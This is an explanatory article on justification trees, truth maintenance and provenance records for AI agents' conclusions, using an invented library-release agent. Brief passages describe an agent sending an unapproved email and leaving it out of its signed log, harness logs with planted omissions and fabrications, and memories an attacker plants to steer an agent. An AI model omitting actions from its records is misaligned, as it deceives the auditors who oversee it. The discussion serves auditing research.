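# Justification trees and provenance records for machine-generated conclusions

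## Conclusions, reasons and records: the basic notions

A justification record is information that a computer program stores about one of its own conclusions. It lists the statements the conclusion came from, the rule used to derive it, and sometimes the later events that should lead the program to withdraw it. Artificial intelligence researchers began building programs that keep such records, called truth maintenance systems, in the 1970s. The subject has become practical again because AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as code scanners and package registries, store their conclusions and act on them later.

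The records become useful when something changes. A program that has stored only "version 2 is safe" has no basis for deciding whether to keep or delete that sentence. If it has also stored the reasons, it can check whether new information affects them.

### The running example

Take an invented case. An AI agent looks after a software library, a package of code that other programs build on, and has to decide whether to release version 2. It has three statements to work from:

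- *s*: a security scan of version 2 passed.
- *k*: the signing key is valid. The publisher signs each version with this cryptographic key, so that anyone can check where a file came from and that nobody has altered it.
- *r*: an outside review covers version 2.

The agent may conclude that version 2 is safe from *s* and *k* together, or from *r* and *k* together. The key belongs to both routes because a clean scan is worth little if somebody could have swapped the file afterwards. Then comes the release rule: release a safe version, unless a security advisory (a published warning of a flaw) is open against it. With the decision at the top and the reasons below, the case looks like this:

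```
release version 2
└── release rule (unless a security advisory is open)
    └── version 2 is safe
        ├── scan route
        │   ├── s   the scan passed
        │   └── k   the signing key is valid
        └── review route
            ├── r   an outside review covers version 2
            └── k   the signing key is valid
```

"Version 2 is safe" and "release version 2" are both *conclusions*, statements or decisions that the agent has derived and stored. The scan route, the review route and the release rule each mark a *justification*, a recorded step that links a conclusion to the statements it was derived from and names the rule used. At the base, *s*, *k* and *r* are *assumptions*, which means only that the agent accepted them and stored no reason for them. A scanner may have run hundreds of checks to produce *s*, but none of those checks is in the tree. The base is where recording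 stopped, and there are often many further reasons that nobody recorded.

The drawing as a whole is a *justification tree*. In *Truth Maintenance*, a 1990 survey, McAllester builds such a tree by starting from the conclusion and fetching its reasons, then the reasons for those, until only premises remain. This method follows a single justification at each step, so on that usage "safe" has two trees, one for each route, which the drawing above combines. McAllester also rules out circles, so no statement may appear among its own reasons. Suppose the agent writes "version 2 is safe" into the release notes and a week later cites those notes as grounds for calling version 2 safe. If the key then fails, the two entries still support each other, but nothing else supports either. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) describes the same problem in algebra. Given x + y = 4, a program can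 derive y = 3 from x = 1, and x = 1 from y = 3. If it checks each step separately, it will go on believing both after neither has any outside support.

Now suppose the publisher revokes the key. The agent has to give up *k*, and since both routes need *k*, it also has to give up "safe" and the release decision. This is *retraction*. The agent no longer has grounds for "safe", but it has no grounds for "unsafe" either, since nobody has found anything wrong with version 2. Retracting the decision also does not recall a package that users have already downloaded. In a footnote to *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) distinguishes lack of belief in a statement from belief in its negation. Doyle's systems marked a statement "in" when it had valid support and "out" when it had none, and treated its negation as a separate statement with its own mark. In Doyle's experience, confusing "out"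 with "false" was the most common cause of records that made no sense, such as a statement whose only justification was that it had no justification.

If the scan result is withdrawn instead, because the scanner turns out to have used an old database, the review route still supports "safe". The two cases require different responses, and the agent can tell them apart only if it has stored both routes.

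An *invalidation condition* is a stated event or state of affairs that requires a stored conclusion to be withdrawn or checked again. For example, "the publisher revokes the signing key" is an invalidation condition for "safe", and "someone opens a security advisory" is one for the release. Under the current rules, an advisory blocks the release but does not affect "safe". A cautious designer might well want to change that.

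### Three questions about one conclusion

Someone who asks why the agent called version 2 safe may want to know what happened during the run, what supports the conclusion, or what would overturn it. Even a good log doesn't necessarily contain the answers to all three questions.

Suppose the agent downloaded version 2 and read the changelog. It then started the scan, lost its connection, started again and got a pass. It checked the key and stored "safe". After that, it found the outside review and added it as a further reason.

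The events of the run belong to *provenance*, the recorded history of how something came about, from what, by which process and through whom. *PROV-DM*, the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C's) standard model for such histories, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing, which a reader can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. W3C's *PROV Primer* gives a broader definition that includes whatever went into producing, delivering or "otherwise influencing" an object. For the library, that includes the changelog, the dropped connection, both scan attempts, the scanner's version number and the reviewer's name.

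The support for the conclusion is much smaller than the log. *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976), a master's thesis proposal at MIT, distinguishes the reasons for a program's belief in a fact, which are the facts it used in the derivation, from the chronological history of its actions. The changelog and the failed scan are therefore not part of the support. The review counts in full, even though the agent found it after storing "safe". Reading the review first would have changed the log but not the tree.

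Neither record can replace the other, because the log doesn't show whether the changelog mattered and the tree doesn't show who did the review. If a reviewer turns out to have been careless in a dozen other cases, provenance is needed to find the conclusions that rest on that person's work.

The tree shows some of what would undo the conclusion "safe". Losing *k* would be enough, as would losing both *s* and *r*, but losing only one of those two would not. A plain list of inputs would not show this, since it would include *s*, *k* and *r* without distinguishing their roles. (Labels and provenance polynomials are compact notations for such alternatives.) The tree also includes the advisory, but only because whoever wrote the release rule made it an exception. No advisory existed during the run, so the log has no entry for it. Other conditions, such as a scan counting for only thirty days,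 are in neither the tree nor the log, so somebody has to write them down if the team wants them to apply.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting a fact changes the right answer for a conclusion that depended on it. They gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 source facts, six of them wrong, had it store yes-or-no conclusions drawn from them, and later corrected the errors. Some of the rules behind the conclusions were shaped like the two routes to "safe": if a "yes" rested on A or B and both held, it is still right after A fails. With a DeepSeek model drawing the conclusions, there were 2,630 pairs of a correction and a stored conclusion that had depended on the corrected fact, and the correction changed the right answer in only 682 of them. A GPT-5.6 model sometimes drew a wrong conclusion at the outset, and in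 17 cases its stored answer was wrong even though the correction had not changed the right answer. Whether a conclusion needs repair therefore also depends on what the agent stored.

The ratio of nearly four to one is unlikely to generalize far, because it reflects the and/or rules that Chae and colleagues chose. On a public test made of lookup chains, where every step is essential, the conclusions that had depended on a changed fact were nearly the same as those that needed repair. A history overstates the damage more when the conclusions have more spare support.

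### Why programs began to store their reasons

In the 1978 memo, Doyle complained that problem-solving programs mixed deduction with computation, much of which went into deciding which deductions to make. Pieces of deduction were therefore scattered through the program's text and execution, where nothing could collect or inspect them. Doyle proposed a separate subsystem to gather and maintain them. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes it as a way of representing the justifications for a program's beliefs, combined with a set of procedures for updating those beliefs when new information comes in.

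Updating is necessary because a problem solver seldom has enough information to proceed by strict deduction and must work from assumptions. One of Doyle's examples is choosing the day of the week for a meeting. A program might settle on Wednesday because it has no reason to prefer another day, and then book a room and draw up a guest list for that day. If a reason against Wednesday turns up, the program has to find everything it based on that choice and leave the rest alone. Ordinary mathematical logic does not need this ability, because a new axiom never invalidates an old proof. Doyle called justifications that new information can invalidate *non-monotonic*. The release rule is non-monotonic because it rests partly on the absence of an advisory.

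Doyle reserved the word "assumption" for beliefs that rest partly on the absence of something, which would make the release decision an assumption and *k* a premise. De Kleer later used it for the primitive statements from which a program derives all others, and *s*, *k* and *r* are assumptions in this sense. Doyle later adopted the term "reason maintenance", which is arguably a better name than "truth maintenance" because these systems maintain a set of reasons and have no access to the truth.

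In de Kleer's account, a problem solver draws inferences and a truth maintenance system records them. In the library case, the agent is the problem solver. It decides that a clean scan (*s*) and a valid key (*k*) make a version safe, then passes the truth maintenance system a short entry, "safe, from *s* and *k*, by the scan rule". When *k* fails, the system works out which conclusions have lost their support, using algorithms that need no knowledge of software.

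The record-keeper handles symbols without interpreting them. In McAllester's example of a car engine, the system stores that P implies Q, but only an outside observer can read P as "the spark plug is sparking" and Q as "the rotor is turning". One record-keeper could therefore serve many kinds of problem solver, and McAllester judged this independent module, more than any particular mechanism inside it, to be Doyle's seminal idea. Because the record-keeper does not interpret the symbols, it also cannot distinguish good reasons from bad ones. If the agent reports that version 2 is safe because its name has seven letters, the record-keeper will store and maintain that justification.

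De Kleer lists three services that the arrangement provides. First, it lets a program draw conclusions that hold "unless there is evidence to the contrary". Second, it keeps the stored beliefs free of contradiction by tracing any contradiction back to the assumptions that produced it. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had already used such tracing in ARS, a program for analysing circuits. The older practice was to undo the program's most recent choice, even if it was irrelevant. Third, it works as a cache, storing finished results so that the program need not repeat an inference. De Kleer shows the saving with a toy puzzle that has three two-way choices and a slow calculation attached to each value. Trying every combination takes 24 of these calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, eight of which the program could easily avoid by recording what depended on what.

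ARS's builders also learned to record every derivation of a fact. Some other systems of the time stored only one at a time, and ARS's builders found that backtracking could then leave facts supporting each other in a circle. In the library example, an agent that had recorded only the scan would drop "safe" on losing *s*, even though the review still supported that conclusion.

Doyle saw a further use in explanation, since a program that has its reasons on file can show them to a person who asks.

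Language-model agents have renewed interest in recording reasons because they use memory as a cache. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, point out that much of the work an agent's memory saves is verification, since an agent that remembers a library passed its checks skips them next time. In one of their simulated histories, a library passes because a model it uses passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. An agent whose memory held only separate facts published it without a check, although every entry had been true when stored. Stale conclusions also impair later reasoning. When Chae and colleagues corrected a source fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, the agent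 answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly, against 99.6% with the conclusion removed. Several groups have returned to truth maintenance, a remedy from the 1970s. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites it in arguing that agents should keep the source, version and reason behind each claim, and *PACMI* (2026) presents its method as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. The old division of labour carries over only in part. Doyle's problem solvers could report exactly which facts a rule had used, whereas in *PACMI* a language model has to infer from prose how new evidence affects an old memory, and it can get that wrong.

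## What a record of an AI system's run contains

Other programs can read the history of the library agent's run only if its parts have agreed-upon names. W3C's PROV standard, published in April 2013, defines such names, and researchers who record the runs of AI agents now build on it.

### The PROV vocabulary

PROV describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does. People, organizations and running software can be agents, so the term covers both the outside reviewer and the AI agent.

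An activity `used` an entity if it began to make use of it, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` the activity that finished producing it. An entity `wasDerivedFrom` another if it is a transformation or update of the other, or a new thing based on it. It `wasAttributedTo` an agent that bears some responsibility for its existence. Here is part of the library run in PROV-N, the standard's notation for human readers, without the lines that declare each entity and activity:

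```
agent(release-agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(reviewer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

used(scan-2, version-2)
wasGeneratedBy(scan-pass, scan-2)              // s

used(assessment, changelog)
used(assessment, scan-pass)
used(assessment, key-valid)                    // k
wasGeneratedBy(safe-1, assessment)
wasDerivedFrom(safe-1, scan-pass)
wasDerivedFrom(safe-1, key-valid)
wasAttributedTo(safe-1, release-agent)

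wasAttributedTo(review, reviewer)              // r
wasDerivedFrom(safe-2, safe-1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasDerivedFrom(safe-2, review)
```

The record has a `used` line for the changelog but no `wasDerivedFrom` line. W3C explains the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but such a chain is not enough to establish it, and the standard deliberately does not specify how to determine whether derivation occurred. Someone has to decide that the changelog contributed nothing, and PROV only records that decision.

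The conclusion appears twice because the agent stored `safe-1` before it found the review, so the review cannot be a source for `safe-1`. Adding the review creates a new entity, `safe-2`, which is a revision of `safe-1`. The conclusion appears only once in the justification tree.

### Why an invalidation entry cannot state a condition

Suppose the publisher revokes the signing key on the morning of December 1. The record gains a line:

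```
wasInvalidatedBy(key-valid, revocation, 2026-12-01T09:00:00)
```

In PROV, invalidation is the start of an entity's destruction, cessation or expiry, after which no activity can use it. The line records something that has happened. W3C named PROV's relations in the past tense to express what happened "as opposed to what may or will happen". PROV has no relation for a condition such as "if the publisher revokes the key, stop relying on `safe-2`". Putting a future date in the time field would not help, because the line would then mean that the key's validity ends on that date, whatever the publisher does.

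One of W3C's examples has the same limitation. A bar offers two beers for the price of one during happy hour, and the record contains a `wasInvalidatedBy` line with the time the offer expired. The condition limiting the offer to happy hour appears only in the entity's long name, which software treats as an arbitrary label.

In another version of the example, a customer called Bob redeems the offer early, which ends the offer and produces two beers. The beers still exist after the offer ends, so invalidating an entity in PROV does not invalidate whatever came from it. Although this is sensible for beer, it is awkward for conclusions. After the revocation, `key-valid` has ended but `safe-2` still stands, unless some other program follows the derivation lines and adds an entry to end it.

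A team can still store the condition in a *plan*, a PROV entity that represents the steps an agent intended to take. The record of an activity could name the release rule, with its advisory exception, as the plan. But W3C does not specify what a plan contains, so a general-purpose PROV tool could identify the rule the agent followed but could not check whether the exception now applies.

### Influence and support

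PROV also lacks a relation for evidence that makes a claim credible. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed how to record what language-model agents do and proposed a common set of relations that includes such a relation. They represent a run as an *execution-provenance graph* with two kinds of node. Evidence units are documents, tool outputs, stored memories and claims, whose content a reader can compare with other content. Execution units are events with an actor and a time span, such as a tool call or a memory read. A log line reading "scan run, result: pass" becomes an execution unit for the scan and an evidence unit for its result.

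Nine relations connect the nodes. Use, Generate and Derive keep their PROV meanings, and Depend-on, Trigger, Update and Invalidate are stricter versions of PROV notions. Support and Contradict are new.

| Relation | When it holds | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software running the agent supplied an item to a step | The assessment received the changelog |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The second scan produced the pass |
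| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same location, such as a memory slot | The entry that mentions the review replaced the earlier "safe" entry |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The agent's note summarizes the scan report |
| Depend-on | With the item missing or different, the step would have behaved differently | Without the scan result, the first assessment would not have reached "safe" |
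| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The dropped connection caused the second scan |
| Support | An item's content, taken as given, makes a claim or a step's precondition credible enough | The review makes "safe" credible |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both hold at the same time | A revocation notice conflicts with a note that the key is valid today |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority ends an item's use as a reason | The notice ends reliance on that note, which stays on file |

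The relations differ in how they can be established. The software that runs an agent, called its *harness*, can log Use and Generate as they happen. Depend-on usually takes an experiment, such as repeating the step without the item. Support takes a judgment about two pieces of content. For example, a company filing that gives revenue of $2.1 billion supports the claim that revenue exceeded $2 billion. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's run can confirm this, and it holds even if the agent never read the filing. A source does not support a claim merely because the agent cited it or because it changed the agent's answer. Annotators need a stated threshold for "credible enough", because without one they will not reproduce each other's labels.

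Derive and Support often occur together, but a claim can derive from a source that does not support it. If the scan report lists two moderate flaws and the agent summarizes it as "no flaws found", the summary derives from the report but is not supported by it. A reader who checks only where the claim came from will find a real source and could miss the error.

A step can use a document without depending on it. The changelog was in the model's context when the agent assessed version 2, so the graph should contain a Use edge from the assessment to the changelog. It should contain no Depend-on edge between them if the agent reaches the same result by the same steps without the changelog. Use therefore overstates dependence whenever a step receives ten documents and only one is necessary. Testing for dependence takes at least one replay per document, and probably more, since a language model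 can respond differently to the same input.

Replay can also miss support for a conclusion when either of two items would have been enough. Suppose the agent had read both the scan result and the review before deciding. Removing either one would leave the verdict at "safe", so a tester who removed one item at a time might conclude that the verdict depended on neither, even though both supported it. The tester would have to remove them together to see that they mattered.

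A false memory can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the agent's memory contains the false entry "the maintainer wants releases out on Fridays", and the agent publishes version 2 on Friday because of it. The entry triggered the publication but did not support it, because the release rule requires a safe version with no open advisory, and a preference for Fridays is irrelevant to both conditions.

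What rules out Support here is that the memory is irrelevant to the precondition, rather than that it is false. Wang and colleagues' test takes an item's content as given. A false memory that "an outside review covers version 2" would therefore count as support for "safe" until better evidence arrived. The annotator would then add a Contradict edge from the new evidence to the memory and an Invalidate edge to any claim that had lost its grounds, and would keep the old edges as history. (The survey's introduction puts it more loosely, and could leave the impression that false memories never support anything.)

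The distinction matters when testing defences against poisoned memories, which an attacker plants to steer an agent. Blocking a memory that triggers bad actions but supports no answers may hardly change the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy could fail to show that the defence works.

### The evidence-support view

A person checking whether "safe" is well founded may want only part of the graph. Wang and colleagues define a reduced version, called *evidence tracing*, that keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges and discards the other five kinds. As with a justification tree, two runs that reach the same claims from the same evidence can look identical in this version, even if they made different tool calls in a different order.

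The procedure also adds a Support-candidate edge to the reduced version wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim through some step of the run and no Support or Invalidate edge already connects the two. This edge marks a possible contribution that nobody has judged yet. In the survey's worked example, the graph keeps seven of its twenty edges and gains four candidates. One candidate connects a discredited memory to the final answer, which is a useful warning for an auditor.

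For the library, the procedure makes the changelog a candidate supporter of "safe" because the assessment used the changelog and generated "safe". It does this even if replay has already shown that the changelog made no difference, because the rule for adding candidates ignores Depend-on edges. The procedure also drops the Trigger edge from the Friday memory to the publication, the edge that someone investigating a premature release would most want. An investigator therefore also needs the full graph.

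Each Support edge runs from one item to one claim, so the separate edges from *s*, *k* and *r* to "safe" do not show the two routes. A plain list of inputs and PROV's derivation lines have the same limitation.

### How the entries get into the record

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a working recorder for AI agents, built on top of PROV. It adds types for an AI agent, its tools, its calls to a model, the prompts and the responses. A programmer marks each tool with a line of code above its definition, and the recorder then stores the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model captures each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. When a tool relies on a model's response, the recorder links the two.

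Souza and colleagues' test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In the planned workflow, sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible adjustments, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice affects the next, so an error in one layer can spread through a print with thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues demonstrated five queries, including one that traces a decision back to the first sensor data and one that finds the prompt behind a surprising choice. They ran the queries on an imitation of the workflow because the live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished, and they gave no figures for accuracy or overhead.

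One query is meant to show how a decision influenced later activities. The recorder follows `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links, which finds what the survey calls Use, and returns a list of everything the decision could have affected. Another query is meant to show the reasoning behind a decision. It returns the text of the model's response, which may not describe how the model arrived at its choice.

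Wang and colleagues label edges by origin. An *instrumented* edge comes from the harness, an *inferred* edge from a later judgment by a person or a model, and a *declared* edge from the agent, for instance when it cites a source or writes a note explaining its decision. They consider declared edges the weakest, because an explanation is another model output, not an observation of the process that led to the answer. Experiments are needed to determine how often cited sources influence a model's answers.

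Even a record of every token would contain no Depend-on or Support edges. The survey recommends logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on replay and careful annotation. That seems right, provided the log keeps the text an annotator would need to read, but by default it may not. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for the fields in agent logs, recommends recording how many tokens a model read and wrote but makes the messages and system instructions optional. A log that follows those defaults would show roughly how much the model read before calling version 2 safe, but not what it read.

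The survey found three gaps in the field. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, debugging and recovering from errors. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action and its repair. The descriptions of the systems it compared do not report any way of protecting their records from later changes.

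These findings cover 71 works, which the authors found by starting from fifteen known ones and following citations in both directions. They screened and rated the works themselves, without an independent second coder, and 17 of the 71 were preprints. The finding about benchmarks is the firmest because it comes from applying a fixed rule to a published table. The finding about combined uses is less firm because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose. Several designs from 2026 now aim specifically to protect against changes.

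### What hashes and signatures establish

A *hash* is a short value computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data does. In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain after an edit, so an outside party should hold a recent hash as a checkpoint. A digital signature adds evidence of whose key signed the entries.

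Together, these measures let a reader tell whether anyone has changed the entries since the checkpoint, but not whether the entries were true when written. If the library agent writes "scan passed" without running the scanner and signs the entry, the signature will still verify. Likewise, a perfectly protected graph can contain a mistaken judgment, such as a wrong Support edge.

A verified log can also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an invented company whose agent may email documents to outsiders only after a person approves. The agent's log is chained and signed, and it passes verification, but it lists three such emails while the company's mail gateway has four from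 the same account.

Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone can establish the company's claim. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, including the signatures and the checkpoint, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so that verdict must be "undecidable". This result holds even if the company never invents entries.

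Refuting the claim is easier. One email is enough if the records tie it to the agent and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it. The invented company's fourth email isn't quite enough, because a person may have sent it from the shared account. Zhao proposes deciding in advance which records would settle a claim and who writes them. The EU AI Act's logging rules don't specify this.

In practice, the party under audit usually writes the whole record. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether outsiders can check an agent's record, also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. People and language models who read the benchmark's records could often name what had gone wrong in a run, in up to nine runs out of ten. They were much worse at judging the record itself. The best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers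 had made, and the two readers who were best at naming faults could not tell what a harness had left out.

The researchers then had a separate program keep its own log of what passed between the harness and the model. In a test that Zhao cites, a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log caught all of them. The test was small and used planted errors, but the result is what one would expect, because a harness that writes a false entry also computes a valid hash for it.

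Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request create the second record. The service signs a receipt of what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. In the library example, the package registry could sign a receipt when version 2 arrives, and the scanning service could sign one for the scan. The owner could then check *s* without relying on the agent's claim that a scan took place. But the agent reads the changelog and weighs the evidence inside its own process, so no outside service can sign receipts for those steps.

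## How alternative lines of support are represented

A flat list of the sources behind "version 2 is safe", {*s*, *k*, *r*}, does not show which sources are needed together and which can replace each other. An agent with only that list can't tell whether the conclusion still holds after a source is lost. If it drops the conclusion after any loss, it will do so needlessly when it loses the scan, but if it tolerates one lost source, it will wrongly keep the conclusion when the key fails.

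Database researchers had the same problem with queries, which combine rows from stored tables into new rows. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) uses *why-provenance* to mean the set of all input rows that contributed to a result, which is a flat list like the agent's. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan) calls that flat set the *lineage* and uses why-provenance to mean a set of sets, one for each combination of rows that is enough to produce the result. In this second sense, the why-provenance of "safe" would be {{*s*, *k*}, {*r*, *k*}}, which separates the two routes.

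### Provenance polynomials

Green and colleagues show what the flat set misses with a table of three rows. They tag the rows p, r and s. (These are only row tags, and have nothing to do with the library's review and scan.)

| Tag | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query pairs rows that agree in the second column and, separately, rows that agree in the third. A row may pair with itself. From each pair, the query keeps the first column of one row and the third column of the other.

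The result (d, e) can be derived in three ways. Row r pairs with itself on the second column, with itself on the third, and with row s on the third, since both have an e there. Green and colleagues multiply the tags of rows used together and add the tags of alternative derivations, which gives r·r + r·r + r·s, or 2r² + rs. The same steps give 2s² + rs for the result (f, e).

Both (d, e) and (f, e) have the flat set {r, s}, but deleting row s removes (f, e) from the query's results and leaves two ways to derive (d, e). The polynomials show this, since setting s to zero leaves 2r² for (d, e) and zero for (f, e).

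The tags must belong to a *commutative semiring*, a set with a 0, a 1, and an addition and a multiplication that don't depend on order or grouping. Multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Subtraction isn't needed. Green and colleagues proved that the usual identities of their query algebra hold for tagged tables exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring, so rewriting a query by those identities doesn't change the provenance of its results.

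In the library case, the scan rule uses *s* and *k* together, the review rule uses *r* and *k* together, and either is enough:

```
safe = sk + rk = (s + r)k
```

To see the effect of losing an assumption, set it to zero:

```
s = 0:          0·k + rk   =  rk
k = 0:          s·0 + r·0  =  0
s = 0, r = 0:   0·k + 0·k  =  0
```

So "safe" still holds if the scan is lost, but not if the key is. A zero means that no derivation is left. Setting the remaining assumptions to 1 gives the number of derivations, which falls from two to one when the scan is lost, so a maintainer could see that the conclusion has only one derivation left.

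A program can compute the polynomial once and reuse it with different kinds of values. If the database table holds five copies of row r and one of row s, 2r² + rs equals 55, the number of copies of (d, e) that the query returns. *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* (Grädel and Tannen, 2024) uses access costs and security clearances as the values. If the scan report were secret and the review and key were public, the polynomial would show that the public could verify "safe" through the review.

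The 2007 method handles only facts that are present, whereas the release rule also depends on the absence of an advisory. Grädel and Tannen give each fact a second tag for its absence and set the product of the two tags to zero. Let *a* stand for an open advisory and *n* for no open advisory, with *an* = 0. The release decision then has the polynomial (*s* + *r*)*kn*. When someone opens an advisory, *n* becomes zero and the release loses its support, but both routes still support "safe".

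Often a full polynomial is more than anyone needs, and Grädel and Tannen list coarser versions that are cheaper to compute:

| What the record keeps | (d, e) | (f, e) | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs | *sk* + *rk* |
| No counts | r² + rs | s² + rs | *sk* + *rk* |
| No counts or exponents | r + rs | s + rs | *sk* + *rk* |
| Only minimal alternatives | r | s | *sk* + *rk* |
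| Flat set | {r, s} | {r, s} | {*s*, *k*, *r*} |

The absorption rule, x + xy = x, keeps only the minimal alternatives. If row r is enough to support a conclusion by itself, the alternative that combines r with s is redundant. The resulting representation is the coarsest in the table that still shows whether a conclusion holds when rows are removed.

### Reliabilities and the shared key

Suppose the team estimates that *s* is right with probability 0.9, *k* with probability 0.95 and *r* with probability 0.8, each independently of the others. Putting these numbers into *sk* + *rk* gives 0.855 + 0.76 = 1.615, which can't be a probability. Ordinary addition double-counts the cases where both routes work.

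The remedy that Green and colleagues take from earlier work on probabilistic databases is to tag each row with an event instead of a number. Multiplication then means that both events happen, addition means that at least one does, and the numbers come in only at the end. For "safe", the key has to be valid and at least one of the two checks has to be right:

```
0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931
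```

It is tempting to work out each route separately and then combine the two as if they were independent:

```
1 − (1 − 0.855) × (1 − 0.76) = 1 − 0.145 × 0.24 ≈ 0.965
```

This is wrong because both routes use *k*, so a bad key defeats both. The mistaken calculation gives 0.965 instead of 0.931, which puts the chance of failure at 3.5%, about half the true 6.9%. The error grows as the checks improve. With a perfect scan and a perfect review, the same calculation would give 0.9975, although the answer cannot exceed the key's 0.95.

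The figure 0.931 is only the probability that at least one recorded route has sound assumptions. Version 2 could still have a flaw that neither the scanner nor the reviewer could find. The figure would be too high if the reviewer had relied on the same scanner, because *s* and *r* would then tend to fail together and the record would not show why.

Grädel and Tannen describe another rule for confidence scores, in which addition means taking the larger of two values. Under this rule, "safe" scores 0.855, the confidence in its best single route. This is reasonable for an agent that has to cite one route, but the backup route does not raise the score. A stored score therefore means little unless the record also includes the rule the program used to combine the inputs.

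### Environments, labels and nogoods

De Kleer's assumption-based system stores the minimal alternatives directly. An *environment* is any set of assumptions, such as {*s*, *k*}. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. If a contradiction follows, the environment is a *nogood*. Each statement has a *label*, a list of environments that meets four conditions:

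- It is consistent: no environment in it is a nogood.
- It is sound: the statement holds in every environment listed.
- It is complete: any consistent environment in which the statement holds contains one of those listed.
- It is minimal: no listed environment contains another.

When the problem solver reports a new justification, the system takes one environment from each premise's label and forms their union, repeating this for every possible combination. It deletes any union that contains a nogood, adds the rest to the conclusion's label, and then deletes any environment in the label that contains another. If the label has changed, the system updates the labels of whatever depends on that conclusion.

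The labels for the library build up as follows:

1. Each assumption starts with a label that contains only itself, so *s* has {{*s*}}, *k* has {{*k*}} and *r* has {{*r*}}.
2. The agent reports "safe, from *s* and *k*". There is only one combination, and "safe" gets the label {{*s*, *k*}}.
3. The agent reports "safe, from *r* and *k*". This adds {*r*, *k*}. Neither environment contains the other, so the label becomes {{*s*, *k*}, {*r*, *k*}}.
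4. The agent enters "no advisory is open" as an assumption *n* and reports "release, from safe and *n*". The release gets {{*s*, *k*, *n*}, {*r*, *k*, *n*}}.

De Kleer recommends adding an extra assumption to a justification that may later fail. If an advisory appears, the agent reports that the assumption *n* contradicts the facts. The environment {*n*} then becomes a nogood, the release's label becomes empty, and the label of "safe" does not change.

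The library example is too simple to show the system deleting environments. In one of de Kleer's examples, the equation x + y = 1 holds in {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds in {A, C} and {D, E}. The program infers y = 0 from the two equations and combines each environment of the first with each environment of the second, which gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. It drops {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the known nogood {A, B, E}. This leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} as the environments for y = 0.

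With the labels in place, the agent can answer a what-if question by comparing sets, before anything has failed. "Safe" holds without the scan, because {*k*, *r*} contains one of the environments in its label, but not without the key, because {*s*, *r*} contains neither. Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time, so it would have to change the beliefs and rework the marks to find out.

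Labels also let a program keep working when its assumptions conflict. Suppose the scan report names build 41 of version 2 and the review names build 42, although the publisher built version 2 only once. The two documents cannot both be right, so {*s*, *r*} is a nogood. "Safe" keeps its full label because neither of its environments includes both *s* and *r*. A stricter conclusion, "two separate checks cleared version 2", would have had the label {{*s*, *k*, *r*}}, but its label is now empty. The system doesn't identify which document is wrong, and a careful team would want to find out before relying on either.

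De Kleer needed a system that could tolerate contradictions to find faults in electronic circuits. The program assumes that every component works, predicts voltages and currents, and compares them with measurements. A contradiction shows that at least one component in a particular set is faulty, but the program still needs the predictions that don't depend on that set. A system that allowed only one consistent collection of beliefs would have to guess which component was faulty before it could continue.

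The label for "safe" and the polynomial *sk* + *rk* contain the same information. Grädel and Tannen's rule that *an* = 0 has the same effect as a nogood with two members. Neither notation records the intermediate steps, so de Kleer's system stores the justifications alongside the labels.

### Trees, graphs and circles

In a justification tree for the library, *k* appears once under each route. A graph can show it once:

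```
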